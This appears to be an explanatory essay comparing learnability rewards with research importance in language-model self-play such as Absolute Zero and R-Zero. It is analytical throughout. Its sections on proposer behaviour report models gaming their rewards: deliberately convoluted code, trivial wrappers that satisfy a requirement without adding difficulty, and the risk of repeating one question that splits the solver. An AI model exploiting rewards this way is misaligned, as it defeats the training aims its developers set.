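# Learnability and Importance as Criteria for Choosing Self-Proposed Research Problems

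## What it means for a problem to be learnable or important

In machine learning, a problem's learnability is a score for how useful it is as practice, based on how often a system solves it. Problems that the system always or never solves score zero, and those it solves about half the time score highest. Engineers use these scores to pick training problems for large language models and, more recently, to train models that write their own problems. In the second case, one model, the proposer, writes a problem. Another model, the solver, often a copy of the first, attempts it several times, and a program called a verifier checks the answers. The solver earns reward for correct answers, while the proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds.

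Some researchers hope that this will lead beyond training. In *LILO*, a study of learnability, Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) look forward to language models that expand human knowledge on their own. To judge whether a score for practice problems can steer a model toward that goal, we need to distinguish two reasons to value a problem. It can be valuable as an exercise, for what the solver learns by working on it, or as research, for what the answer is worth to anyone else.

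A problem can be learnable without being important, or important without being learnable. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (Foster and Foerster, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, includes a school problem about a Mrs. Smith who brings $500 to a boutique, finds that she needs two-fifths more, gets a 15% discount, and must work out how much she is still short. A small language model got this right in four of its eight attempts, which makes it an ideal exercise, but nobody needs the answer, $95. A cure for cancer would be enormously valuable, but a solver that never finds one gets nothing to learn from. A problem can also be both learnable and important, such as a lemma that a model proves in some of its attempts and that mathematicians need for a larger proof.

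A problem's value as an exercise also depends on who is solving it and when, whereas a cure is equally valuable whoever finds it. Once the model has mastered discounts, it can learn nothing more from Mrs. Smith's problem, though a weaker model still could.

### How a solver learns from checked answers

Reinforcement learning is training by reward. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from probabilities that its parameters determine, so eight attempts at one problem usually differ. The verifier marks each attempt 1 if correct and 0 if not. The training program then subtracts the average of the eight marks from each mark to get that attempt's advantage. It adjusts the parameters so that tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens in attempts with a negative advantage become less probable.

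Suppose three of eight attempts succeed. The average reward is 0.375, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.625 and each wrong one −0.375, and the model shifts toward the correct three. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the rewards don't change the model.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derived the size of the update for GRPO, a widely used training method that also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the marks. When k of G attempts are correct, the update is √(k(G − k))/G multiplied by a term for the contrast between correct and incorrect attempts. For eight attempts, the first factor is 0.5 when half are correct, about 0.33 when only one is correct, and zero when all get the same mark. Using the recorded solve rates of 215,608 mathematics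 problems in the Big-Math dataset, they calculated that 44% of groups of eight attempts would get identical marks and so teach the model nothing.

A hard problem takes many attempts to learn from, but only a problem that the solver never gets right is useless under this method. If a solver succeeds once in twenty attempts on average, about two-thirds of its groups of eight will contain no success, but larger groups help. Bay and Yearick put the group size needed to recover 95% of the full update at 69 for such a problem, against 11 for one that the solver gets right half the time. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, a 2026 paper, examined 190 competition problems on which a small model's 512 attempts had either all succeeded or all failed. The advantages vanished, and what remained of the update came mostly from a separate term that keeps the model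 close to its starting point.

Even then, the signal is missing because each attempt is compared with the average of all the attempts, and other methods can avoid this. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes several, including one that derives a training signal from the model's uncertainty about individual tokens when every attempt gets the same score.

### The usual score and what training on it achieves

The standard learnability score is the variance of a single pass/fail mark R, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The average of R is the solve rate p, the probability that R is 1. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, R² always equals R, so the average of R² is also p. Variance is the average of the square minus the square of the average, so the score is p − p², or p(1 − p).

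| Solve rate p | Learnability p(1 − p) | Chance that eight attempts all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 43% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |

Foster and Foerster repeat an intuitive interpretation from earlier work, in which p is the chance of a success to learn from, 1 − p is the room left for improvement, and the product p(1 − p) is a rough estimate of the gain. The score is symmetric, so a problem that the solver has almost mastered counts as much as one that it can barely do. The score doesn't depend on the problem's subject.

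Foster and colleagues supported this intuition mathematically. For a small training step, the expected improvement is roughly proportional to the squared length of the gradient, which points in the direction in parameter space where the average reward rises fastest. They proved that, for several common training methods, this squared length is at most p(1 − p) times a factor that measures how sensitive the model's token probabilities are to its parameters. The proof assumes that certain products of gradients and advantages are uncorrelated. It does not cover the version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation, and Bay and Yearick's formula is the better guide for that case.

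The theorem gives an upper bound on how much a step can improve the model, so low learnability means that the step can't help much, but high learnability doesn't guarantee that it will. According to the abstract in the NeurIPS 2025 record of *LILO*, the method maximises expected improvement, but an upper bound can't support a claim that strong.

The experiments are small but encouraging. At each step, the LILO method draws a pool of existing questions, usually four times as many as it needs, has the model attempt each one eight times, and trains on those with the highest estimated p(1 − p). With models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, final test accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points across five combinations of training method and dataset. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it rose from 19.1% to 21.8% with a training method called PPO. The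 runs using LILO matched the best accuracy of the ordinary runs in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps. Counting steps slightly overstates the saving, because the additional attempts take time. For PPO, Foster and colleagues report 280 seconds per step with LILO and 220 without it, so taking 2.5 times fewer steps saves about half the time.

They also describe where the score fails. A model that had already been through heavy reinforcement learning barely improved, although many questions still scored high for it. A question can also score high when there is nothing to learn from it, such as "I just flipped a coin. Is it head or tails?" A guesser gets it right half the time, so it earns the maximum of 0.25. (A reward for learning progress, the rise in solve rate with practice, would not reward this question.) The score also doesn't measure whether a question is worth learning, by which they mean,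 for example, relevant to the test. These problems all make p(1 − p) an imperfect measure of a question's value as practice, which is a separate matter from the worth of its answer.

### From PowerPlay to language models

The idea of a machine that sets itself problems just beyond its ability is older than language models. *POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) describes a program that searches for a new task paired with a modification of the current solver. It accepts a pair if the old solver can't do the task, the modified one can, and the modified one can still do everything learned before. The search favours pairs that are quick to find and check, so the program keeps adding the simplest task it can't yet solve.

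Schmidhuber lists this greed for easy discoveries as a drawback, because a run of them may keep the system, at least for a time, from learning to solve hard tasks. Easy tasks are expected to run out soon, since each new skill also solves many tasks that nobody has tried. That seems plausible for a solver of limited capacity, but it is less reassuring in a domain like school arithmetic, where one can create endless word problems by changing the shopper and the discount. Even a system that runs out of easy tasks moves on to harder ones, which aren't necessarily more important.

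In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2017), Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues turned the scheme into a game between two copies of one agent, Alice and Bob. Alice acts in a simulated world, for example by moving through a maze and flipping switches, and then stops. Bob must undo what she did or, if the world can be reset, repeat it. Bob loses reward for every unit of time he takes. Alice's reward is the amount by which Bob's time exceeds hers, or zero if Bob is quicker. Her best policy is therefore to find the simplest task that Bob can't complete.

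Unlike p(1 − p), this reward is highest when Bob fails at a task that Alice finished quickly. Alice can't set impossible tasks because she has to carry out each one herself, a safeguard that a model writing mathematics problems doesn't automatically have. Sukhbaatar and colleagues also tested whether the game helped Bob learn a goal that they had chosen. In the maze, the goal was to reach a flag, and Bob learned to do so in fewer attempts than an agent without self-play. The tasks that Alice invented were valuable only because they helped him learn this.

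Later work on simulated mazes and robots supplied the p(1 − p) score that Foster and Foerster brought to language models. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) trace self-play research up to Absolute Zero and R-Zero, in which a language model writes all the problems. They find that such training works best where a program can check the answers, which limits the kinds of problem a proposer can usefully write.

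### Importance and the choice of what to pursue

Importance is how much a problem's answer is worth to a field or to the world, regardless of who finds it. It has no formula like p(1 − p), partly because an answer can have several kinds of value and may have one without the others. An accurate forecast is useful in practice even if nobody understands why it works. Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026) point out in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* that a theory can also explain a phenomenon without predicting it.

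Usefulness for further work is a separate kind of importance. In his 1986 talk *You and Your Research*, the mathematician Richard Hamming recalled solving equations for a military job by what he called a crummy method, then redoing the work with an elegant one. The customer gained nothing because the results were the same, but other people used the published method for years. Importance also depends on who is judging it. Brown (2010), in *Genuine Problems and the Significance of Science*, discusses and criticises the philosopher Philip Kitcher's account, on which the significance of research is relative to a context and a purpose. Anyone who scores importance with a single number has to decide, explicitly or implicitly, whose purposes count.

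Researchers consider more than importance when choosing problems, and philosophers of science call what they weigh pursuitworthiness. The idea goes back to Larry Laudan, who in 1977 distinguished between deciding which theory to accept and deciding which to work on. A theory with little evidence behind it may still be worth working on. Fischer (2025), in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, names three considerations: the knowledge to be gained, the likelihood of gaining it, and the cost. In the simplest formal version, one multiplies the gain by the likelihood and weighs the result against the cost.

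The solve rate can serve in that sum as an estimate of the likelihood of success. With gain and cost fixed, a higher chance of success always makes a project more attractive, whereas learnability, p(1 − p), falls once p passes one half, since a solver that usually succeeds has little left to learn. A large enough gain can also make up for a low chance of success. Suppose a solver gets one problem right once in a hundred attempts and another half the time, and the answer to the first is worth a thousand times as much. The first problem's expected gain per attempt is then twenty times greater, though its learnability is about twenty-five times smaller. If a verifier can recognise the correct answer, research needs the solver to succeed only once. The sum also needs a figure for the gain, which the solve rate can't provide, and Fischer concedes that general guidelines for comparing gains are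 very limited.

Human scientists lean toward solvable problems too. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) observed that scientists doing "normal science", the routine work within an accepted framework, choose problems they can assume have solutions. He compared these problems to puzzles, which test skill and whose outcomes need not matter. Curing cancer or securing a lasting peace often doesn't qualify as a puzzle because it may have no solution. Kuhn thought this preference for solvable problems was one reason normal science seems to advance so fast, but he warned that it can also cut a community off from socially important problems. Hamming counted a problem as important only if someone had a "reasonable attack" on it, so he excluded time travel, teleportation and antigravity, whatever their consequences. His criterion is closer to pursuitworthiness than to importance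 as defined above. Yet he also complained that most scientists spend their time on safe work they don't expect to matter, and reported that great scientists keep 10 to 20 important problems in mind while waiting for a way to attack them. A proposer that gets no reward for problems with a solve rate of zero has no incentive to keep such a list.

Some authors expect AI to strengthen the preference for tractable problems. Ting and colleagues worry that unspoken standards for what deserves pursuit will shift toward whatever AI makes easy, and *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that current systems favour measurable, data-rich problems. Both are position papers. Their warnings resemble an old one about people, known as the streetlight effect, which is the tendency to study what is easy to investigate rather than what is worth knowing.

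A better judge of proposals would address part of this worry. Chen and colleagues distinguish judging a given research direction from deciding which questions deserve an answer. Researchers can test how well models judge proposals, and in one benchmark of 1,099 research proposals, twelve leading models were too optimistic about which were sound. Deciding what to ask comes before any such test, and Chen and colleagues leave it out of their ranking of verifiers.

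## Absolute Zero: rewarding problems the solver sometimes gets right

Absolute Zero trains a language model on programming puzzles that the model itself writes. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) proposed the method because they expected the supply of good human-written problems to run short as models improve. The model is both proposer and solver, and a Python interpreter is the verifier. The proposer's reward for a valid puzzle depends only on how often the solver succeeds, so the method shows fairly directly what a learnability reward selects for.

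### How the loop works

Every puzzle has a program, an input, and the output that the program returns for that input. For example, a program that doubles a number and adds 3 returns 11 for the input 4. In a deduction task, the solver receives the program and the input and has to predict the output. In an abduction task, it receives the program and the output and has to find an input that produces that output. Any such input counts as correct. In an induction task, it receives several input-output pairs and a short message from the proposer, and has to write a program that also works on inputs it wasn't given.

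Training starts from one trivial program, which returns its input unchanged. The model first writes a stock of puzzles without any updates to its parameters, and then repeats these steps 500 times:

1. The proposer sees six earlier puzzles from the stock and writes a new program with an input. Its instructions are to make the puzzle different from the examples and hard to work out. For induction tasks, it sees one earlier program and writes a set of inputs and a message.
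2. The interpreter runs each new program twice. It rejects programs that crash, return nothing, give different outputs on the two runs, or use forbidden modules such as those for random numbers and dates. The output of a valid program becomes the official answer, and the puzzle joins the stock.
3. The solver makes eight attempts at each new puzzle, which give the proposer's reward, and a separate attempt for its own training. The interpreter checks the answers.
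4. A single update adjusts the model's parameters, using the rewards from both roles and all three task types.

An invalid proposal earns −1, so it does worse than a valid puzzle that the solver never gets right, which earns 0.

Absolute Zero compares each reward with the average for the same role and task type, whereas GRPO compares several attempts at the same problem. A failed attempt at an impossible puzzle therefore still gets a negative advantage, and the update makes that wrong answer less likely. Over many attempts, though, these changes cancel out, so an impossible puzzle adds noise without helping the solver improve.

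### The proposer's reward

If the solver gets k of n attempts right, the measured solve rate is k/n and the proposer's reward is 1 − k/n, except that the reward is 0 when k is 0 or n. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.125 for seven successes, 0.5 for four and 0.875 for one. A single lucky success therefore raises a puzzle's reward from 0 to 0.875, the maximum for eight attempts.

Because the measured rate varies by chance, a puzzle with a true solve rate of p will earn different amounts on different occasions. Its average is easy to work out if the attempts are independent. Without the special rule for k = 0, the average would be 1 − p. That rule replaces a reward of 1 with 0 whenever all n attempts fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. (The rule for k = n changes nothing, since 1 − 1 is already 0.) The expected reward is therefore

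1 − p − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For n = 8, the expected reward peaks at about 0.65 when p is near 0.26, so the proposer does best with harder puzzles than it would under p(1 − p). It is only about 0.067 at p = 0.01, and 0 at p = 0.

The average reward peaks at a solve rate of p = 1 − n^(−1/(n − 1)), where n is the number of attempts the solver makes. For 64 attempts, the peak is at about 0.06. A problem with p = 0.01 then earns about 0.46 on average, seven times as much as with eight attempts. An engineer can push the proposer toward harder problems by giving the solver more attempts, but a problem with a solve rate of zero earns nothing however many attempts the solver makes.

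### What the training achieved

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks. The overall score is the average of the coding and mathematics averages.

| Starting model | Coding, before → after | Mathematics, before → after | Overall gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 5.7 |
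| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 13.2 |

Among the three coder models, the gain grew with size. Mathematics scores rose more than coding scores in every row, although all the training puzzles were about programs. The 7B coder model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 problems collected by people. Llama, however, gained more from training on human-collected mathematics problems (4.5 points) than from Absolute Zero (3.2 points).

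These results show that a model can learn a good deal from its own puzzles, but they give much less evidence about the effect of the proposer's reward. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B only as a solver, its overall score reached 45.4, compared with 46.8 when they trained both roles. Rewarding the proposer therefore accounted for only 1.4 of the 7 points gained. Removing the past examples shown to the proposer lowered the score by more, about 3 points.

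*CompassPlay* (2026) later found a similarly modest effect when comparing several proposer rewards on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The model scored 56.9% on coding and 47.7% on mathematics with Absolute Zero's reward, compared with 55.0% and 48.0% when only the solver was trained. Both differences are imprecise because there was only one solver-only run. If the reward has so little effect on what the model learns, it may also have affected the choice of puzzles less than its formula suggests, at least in runs of a few hundred steps.

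### Five problems with a worth attached

Suppose someone could assign a number to the value of each problem's answer. The five problems below, along with their solve rates and values, are invented to show whether the reward depends on importance. A program could check an answer to any of them, and the solver attempts each one eight times.

| Problem | Solve rate p | Worth | Expected reward | Expected reward × worth |
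|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output of a list-shuffling puzzle | 0.25 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Find an input that crashes an ambulance dispatch program | 0.25 | 50 | 0.65 | 32 |
| Add up a shopping list | 0.9 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Speed up a widely used compression program | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.067 | 67 |
| Find a fast way to factor very large numbers | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |

The list-shuffling puzzle and the dispatch bug earn the same reward, though one answer is worth fifty times as much as the other. The shopping list earns more than the compression problem. Changing the worth column wouldn't affect these rewards, because the formula doesn't include worth.

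Multiplying by worth changes the order of the problems that the solver can sometimes solve. The compression problem rises from fourth place to first, and the dispatch bug moves well ahead of the list-shuffling puzzle. The factoring problem stays at zero no matter how much it is worth.

In practice, a problem can be out of reach even if its solve rate is above zero. With 64 proposals per step for each of the three task types, a 500-step run produces at most 96,000 puzzles and 768,000 attempts to solve them. If the solver succeeded at some problem once in ten million attempts, and every proposal in the run were that problem, the chance of seeing even one success would be about 7%. A large enough worth would make the expected product high, but the proposer would almost certainly never receive it.

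### Three filters

People might lump three separate features of Absolute Zero together as a bias toward easy research: a program must be able to check the answer, the solver must sometimes succeed, and nothing filters problems by importance. A better verifier would allow more kinds of problem, and more attempts would allow harder ones, but neither change would help the proposer choose problems whose answers matter.

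Requiring that a program can check the answer excludes many problems. Absolute Zero doesn't even accept programs that use random numbers, although Zhao and colleagues think such programs would be worth including in future versions. There is good evidence that the training needs some check like this. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model in a similar loop to predict the outputs of Python programs. When only programs that ran and gave consistent outputs could enter the training pool, accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71%. When any readable proposal could enter, accuracy fell below 1% under all four combinations of rewards they tried. The pool filled with programs whose output depended on incidental details of the computer's state or on how it displayed numbers, and even a solver rewarded for matching the recorded output couldn't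 learn from them.

*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) argues that in fields without a verifier, proposers will favour clean, familiar tasks and neglect rare but demanding ones, such as those involving subtle metaphors. It also points out that without a measure of success, nobody can tell which tasks are at the right level for the solver. Dropping the requirement for a checkable answer would therefore not be enough to let a proposer pursue important questions, because there would be nothing to base its reward on.

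Requiring that the solver sometimes succeeds limits the proposer to problems the model can already solve some of the time. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, give a formal argument that training can't remove this limit. This type of update reweights the answers that the model produces, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero. If every correct answer to a problem has zero probability in the starting model, the trained model won't find one either.

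The theorem rarely applies exactly as stated, because language models give almost every string of text some tiny probability above zero. Chae and colleagues therefore add a version for answers whose probability is very small. This version limits how much the combined probability of such answers can grow in one update, but modest growth can compound over hundreds of updates. The argument also treats each problem separately, whereas practice on one problem changes how a model answers others. Training on programming puzzles improved performance in mathematics, for example, and practice on easier problems might similarly help a model solve one it could not solve before.

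Their experiments give the claim some support. They gave the models many attempts at each benchmark problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The self-play model did better than the original when both had few attempts, but the original did slightly better when both had many. This would be expected if training mostly made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. However, the difference at many attempts was not statistically significant, and they tested only a 3B and a 7B model.

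The solve rate doesn't fully measure even a puzzle's value as an exercise, since two tasks with the same rate can train different skills. *CompassPlay* instead gives a high reward to a puzzle when learning its solution would change the solver's parameters in much the same direction as learning the solutions to 32 chosen mathematics problems. This reward beat Absolute Zero's by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), similarly lists relevance, solvability and diversity among the things that make generated tasks useful. In both cases, a task's relevance depends on whether it trains abilities that people have chosen, not on whether its answer is worth knowing.

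### When the filters lower average importance

A reward that ignores a problem's worth doesn't necessarily favour worthless problems. Its effect depends on how worth and difficulty are correlated, and on what the proposer would have written without the reward.

Suppose a proposer can write easy problems that the solver gets right 90% of the time, harder ones that it gets right 25% of the time, and problems that it never solves, and that their answers are worth 1, 10 and 100 respectively. If the proposer wrote equal numbers of each, the average worth would be 37. If it wrote them in proportion to their expected reward, it would write none of the problems the solver never solves, and the average would fall to 8.8.

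Suppose instead that the proposer had never written unsolved problems. Equal numbers of the easy and harder problems have an average worth of 5.5, and the same reward raises that to 8.8. If worth is unrelated to difficulty, the reward doesn't change the average in either case. The complaint that learnability steers a system away from importance is therefore correct when the system would otherwise have spent much of its effort on valuable problems it couldn't solve, but wrong when it would otherwise have written easy sums.

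Difficulty is a poor guide to the worth of problems that a model invents, though there is some reason to expect the two to go together in research, where people have already answered many of the easy questions that mattered. One puzzle that Zhao and colleagues reproduce is supposed to reconstruct a matrix from a jumbled list. The program fills a grid in zigzag order and reads it out again, but never carries out the further transformation it is supposed to perform. It uses only the length of the list, so any list of twenty items is a correct answer. A solver might well find this hard to see, but nobody would benefit if it succeeded.

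Similarly, requiring checkable answers lowers the average importance of the proposed problems in fields where the most valuable questions need a clinical trial or years of observation. It need not do so in mathematics, because a proof checker can verify a proof of a famous theorem by the same rules as a proof of an exercise.

### The case for the reward

Zhao and colleagues designed the reward to train a solver, not to choose a research programme, so much of the criticism above doesn't apply to its intended use. The reward also discourages proposing easy problems, a common form of timidity, since a puzzle the solver gets right 90% of the time earns less than a sixth as much as one it gets right 25% of the time.

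The reward favors harder puzzles as the solver improves. A puzzle with a solve rate of 0.01 earns the proposer 0.067 on average. If practice on other puzzles raises the rate to 0.25, the same puzzle earns 0.65. When the solver has nearly mastered it, at 0.9, it earns 0.10, so the proposer has to find something harder. Over a long enough run, such a system could in principle reach problems that were far beyond it at the start.

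This defence is convincing as long as the puzzles are only for practice, but weaker if the same rule decides what a system investigates. Zhao and colleagues consider broader uses, mentioning scientific experiments as a possible extension and describing agents that learn which tasks to learn from and how to find them. Experiments take money and laboratory time, so someone has to care about the result, and a solve rate of one in four doesn't give them a reason to care.

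### What proposers write as training goes on

Absolute Zero's puzzles became harder during training. Chae and colleagues took 800 deduction puzzles from different points in a training run and had both the original and trained versions of the 7B coder model attempt each one eight times. Later puzzles had lower solve rates and led to longer answers. Zhao and colleagues also found that programs became more complex, and that both programs and answers became more varied, though they rewarded none of these changes directly.

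Some of the added difficulty was probably just tangled code. When the solver reconstructed programs in induction tasks, its versions were slightly simpler on average than the proposer's, by 0.27 on a standard complexity score. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the proposer often makes its code more convoluted than necessary. At one point in the Llama run, the model wrote in its reasoning that it would design an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted" function. This was a sensible response, since the proposer was told to write something hard and rewarded for problems the solver usually got wrong.

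Changing the target difficulty made little difference. Chae and colleagues replaced the reward with 1 − 2|k/n − 0.5|, which is highest when the solver succeeds on exactly half its attempts. Bay and Yearick calculate that GRPO learns fastest at that success rate, but validation accuracy fell by 2% in this experiment. Absolute Zero uses a different update rule, which may partly explain the result. Chae and colleagues conclude that adjusting the reward alone is not enough and that other parts of the system matter more.

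Zhao and colleagues had also tried several additions. They rewarded the proposer for complex code, for programs unlike the examples in its prompt, and for inputs and outputs that had rarely come up before, but none of these rewards helped much. They also tried to increase difficulty by requiring new programs to call earlier ones. The proposer often met this requirement with a program that just returned the earlier program's result, which made the puzzle no harder. Starting from human-written LeetCode problems, which programmers use to practise for job interviews, improved coding scores early on, but the advantage disappeared with further training and mathematics scores ended up lower. All of these attempts aimed at better practice, so their failure doesn't show how a reward for importance would do. The shortcut with earlier programs does suggest that a proposer would tend towards the easiest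 way to satisfy such a reward.

Proposers also get better at meeting formal requirements. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to long tasks in computer applications. During training, the share of proposals that passed a rule-based filter rose from about 45% to 80%. The filter checked, for example, that each task had a list of subtasks without repetition and mentioned only things the proposer had come across. Task descriptions also grew from about 25 to 35 tokens and listed more subtasks, though the paper cautions that longer descriptions don't show that the tasks were better.

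Pu and colleagues found that the supply of useful puzzles eventually dwindles. Their best-behaved runs learned quickly for about 160 steps, while the proposer was contributing new problems, then more slowly until about step 440 by reusing old ones. After that they stopped improving. By then, fewer than 1% of proposals were entering the training pool. They attribute the shortage to a mismatch between the puzzles' difficulty and the solver's ability, since letting in more faulty programs didn't help. They suggest occasionally adding problems from outside. If other systems stall in the same way, it is doubtful that a proposer will eventually reach important problems, because it may run out of suitable new ones long before then.

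The clearest evidence about what harder tasks consist of comes from *Trace2World* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt 50 phone apps as simulations from 1,570 recordings of people using them and trained an agent to carry out tasks such as ordering food. A generator then wrote new tasks. In one version, the generator received feedback on which tasks were currently difficult for the agent, and could revise a task up to twice if the agent's four attempts gave nearly uniform results. In a control version, the same generator wrote tasks without feedback or revisions.

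With feedback, the agent's pass rate on valid new tasks fell from 41% to 29%. A separate, fixed solver's pass rate fell only from 71% to 66%, so the tasks had become harder mainly for this agent. The agent could learn from about three-quarters of the selected tasks, compared with under half in the control version. After training, the agent succeeded on 61.1% of benchmark tasks with feedback and 56.9% without.

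The harder tasks combined familiar operations in longer sequences whose steps depended more on each other, such as returning to an earlier order or acting on a condition discovered along the way. They introduced no new kinds of app behaviour, because Wang and colleagues rejected any task that needed behaviour absent from the recordings, which the simulation could not reliably reproduce. The result is therefore consistent with the worry that learnability produces incremental problems, but it doesn't show that learnability was the cause. Training on these tasks still improved the agent's performance on tasks it had never trained on. Every training task used a single app, yet success on tasks that required moving between two apps rose from 26.0% to 50.7% after training.

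## R-Zero: rewarding questions on which the solver disagrees with itself

Absolute Zero needs a Python interpreter to check answers, so its proposer can only write puzzles about programs. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu et al., 2025) uses no verifier. Its proposer writes mathematics questions in ordinary English, and it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. This allows a much wider range of questions, but the proposer is now rewarded most when the solver disagrees with itself, which can happen because a question is hard or because it is unclear.

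### Training on majority answers

R-Zero starts with two copies of one base model, a proposer and a solver, and trains them in turn. Each iteration has three stages:

1. The proposer writes questions, with instructions to make them too hard for most advanced high-school students. The solver, whose parameters stay fixed, answers each question ten times. The share of answers that match the most common one, p, determines the proposer's reward.
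2. The updated proposer writes 8,000 new questions, and the solver again answers each one ten times. A question enters the training set only if between three and seven answers match the majority answer, which becomes its label.
3. The solver trains on these questions while the proposer stays fixed. It earns 1 for an answer that matches the label and 0 for any other.

The proposer has to supply its own answer to each question too, but R-Zero doesn't use it as the label.

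The proposer's reward is 1 − 2|p − 1/2|. It is 1 when half the answers agree, 0.4 when eight of the ten agree, and 0 when they all do. p is a share of votes, and *Learning What to Practice* (2026), which keeps the same reward, describes it that way, although Huang and colleagues call it the solver's "empirical accuracy". A question therefore earns 0 when all ten answers are the same, whether that answer is right or wrong. Unlike Absolute Zero's reward, this one can be high for a problem that the solver never gets right. For example, a question earns the maximum if the solver gives one wrong number five times and never finds the right answer.

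Huang and colleagues justify the peak at one half with a theorem that the distance between the current solver and an ideal one is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where β is a training constant. The ideal solver is the one that earns the highest training reward. With majority labels, that means matching the majority answer, whether or not it is right.

A proposer could exploit this reward by finding one question that splits the solver evenly and asking it repeatedly. To discourage this, R-Zero groups the questions in each batch by BLEU, a score for overlap in wording, and subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward for every question in that group. If a group contains 32 of a batch's 128 questions, each of the 32 loses 0.25.

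### A hard question and an unclear one

*R-Diverse* (Li, He et al., 2026) reproduces questions from this kind of training. One asks for the total number of inversions in all orderings of the numbers 1 to 10 whose first five numbers are increasing. An inversion is a pair of numbers in which the larger comes first. There are 10!/5! = 30,240 such orderings. The 10 pairs within the first five places never form an inversion, and the other 35 pairs do so half the time on average. That gives an average of 17.5 inversions per ordering and a total of 529,200. A solver that forgets the restriction when counting pairs will use all 45 and get 680,400.

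In another question, a mayor gives each of 20 houses "a unique color from a palette of 10 colors" so that neighbouring houses differ, and the task is to count the ways to do this. If "unique" means that no two houses share a colour, there are none, because there aren't enough colours. If it means that each house gets a single colour, there are ten choices for the first house and nine for each of the others, or 10 × 9¹⁹ ways.

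Suppose that the solver's ten answers split evenly on both questions:

| | Orderings | Houses |
|---|---|---|
| Five answers | 529,200 | 0 |
| Five answers | 680,400 | 10 × 9¹⁹ |
| Majority share p | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reward before any repetition penalty | 1 | 1 |
| Passes the filter | Yes | Yes |
| Correct answer | 529,200 | Depends on the meaning of "unique" |

The two questions earn the same reward, although one requires better reasoning from the solver and the other needs clearer wording. Disagreement can come from difficulty or confusion, and no formula based only on p can separate the two. More attempts wouldn't help, since a thousand answers split 500 to 500 would also earn a reward of 1.

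Huang and colleagues expected the filter to remove many unclear questions, because very low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous. This works when confusion produces many different answers, but a question with two plausible readings can fall in the middle of the range that the filter keeps. In their experiments, removing the filter lowered the general reasoning score by about six points, but the filter also removes easy questions, so the drop doesn't show that it removes unclear ones.

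Later evidence suggests that the filter eventually passes invalid questions at a higher rate than valid ones. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) sampled 200 questions from each of five rounds of R-Zero and had a much stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, judge whether they were valid. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Among the fifth-round questions that passed the filter, it was 27.64%, which implies that an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one. The paper also compared training on the original questions with training on a matched set in which GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired the invalid ones. The results indicated that invalid questions contributed to the solver's decline.

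### Early gains and worsening labels

R-Zero works well at first. Over three iterations, Qwen3-4B-Base gained 6.49 points on average across seven mathematics benchmarks. Huang and colleagues also report a gain of 7.54 points in general reasoning, but a quarter of that score is the mathematics average. On the three general benchmarks alone, the gain was 7.89 points. Three other base models gained between 2.1 and 5.5 points in mathematics.

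Training the proposer accounts for much of the improvement. The solver's mathematics score reached 44.36 when an untrained proposer wrote the questions, compared with 48.06 after one iteration with a trained proposer. This 3.7-point difference is larger than in Absolute Zero, where rewarding the proposer added 1.4 points. *SPICE* (2025) compared several proposer rewards within a single system and reported an overall score of 43.6 with R-Zero's reward, 40.7 with Absolute Zero's, and 44.9 with a reward based on variance, which did best. Disagreement among the solver's answers therefore seems to be a useful guide to what it should practise, at least early in training.

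The gains didn't last, and the majority labels became less accurate throughout. Huang and colleagues measured label accuracy in two separate analyses, using answers from GPT-4o in one and Gemini in the other as the reference:

| Iteration | Mathematics score | Labels matching GPT-4o | Labels matching Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.58 | – | – |
| 1 | 48.06 | 79% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 48.44 | 69% | 56.2% |
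| 3 | 49.07 | 63% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 46.52 | – | 42.2% |

Li and colleagues continued for a fifth iteration, after which the score was 42.9, almost back where it started.

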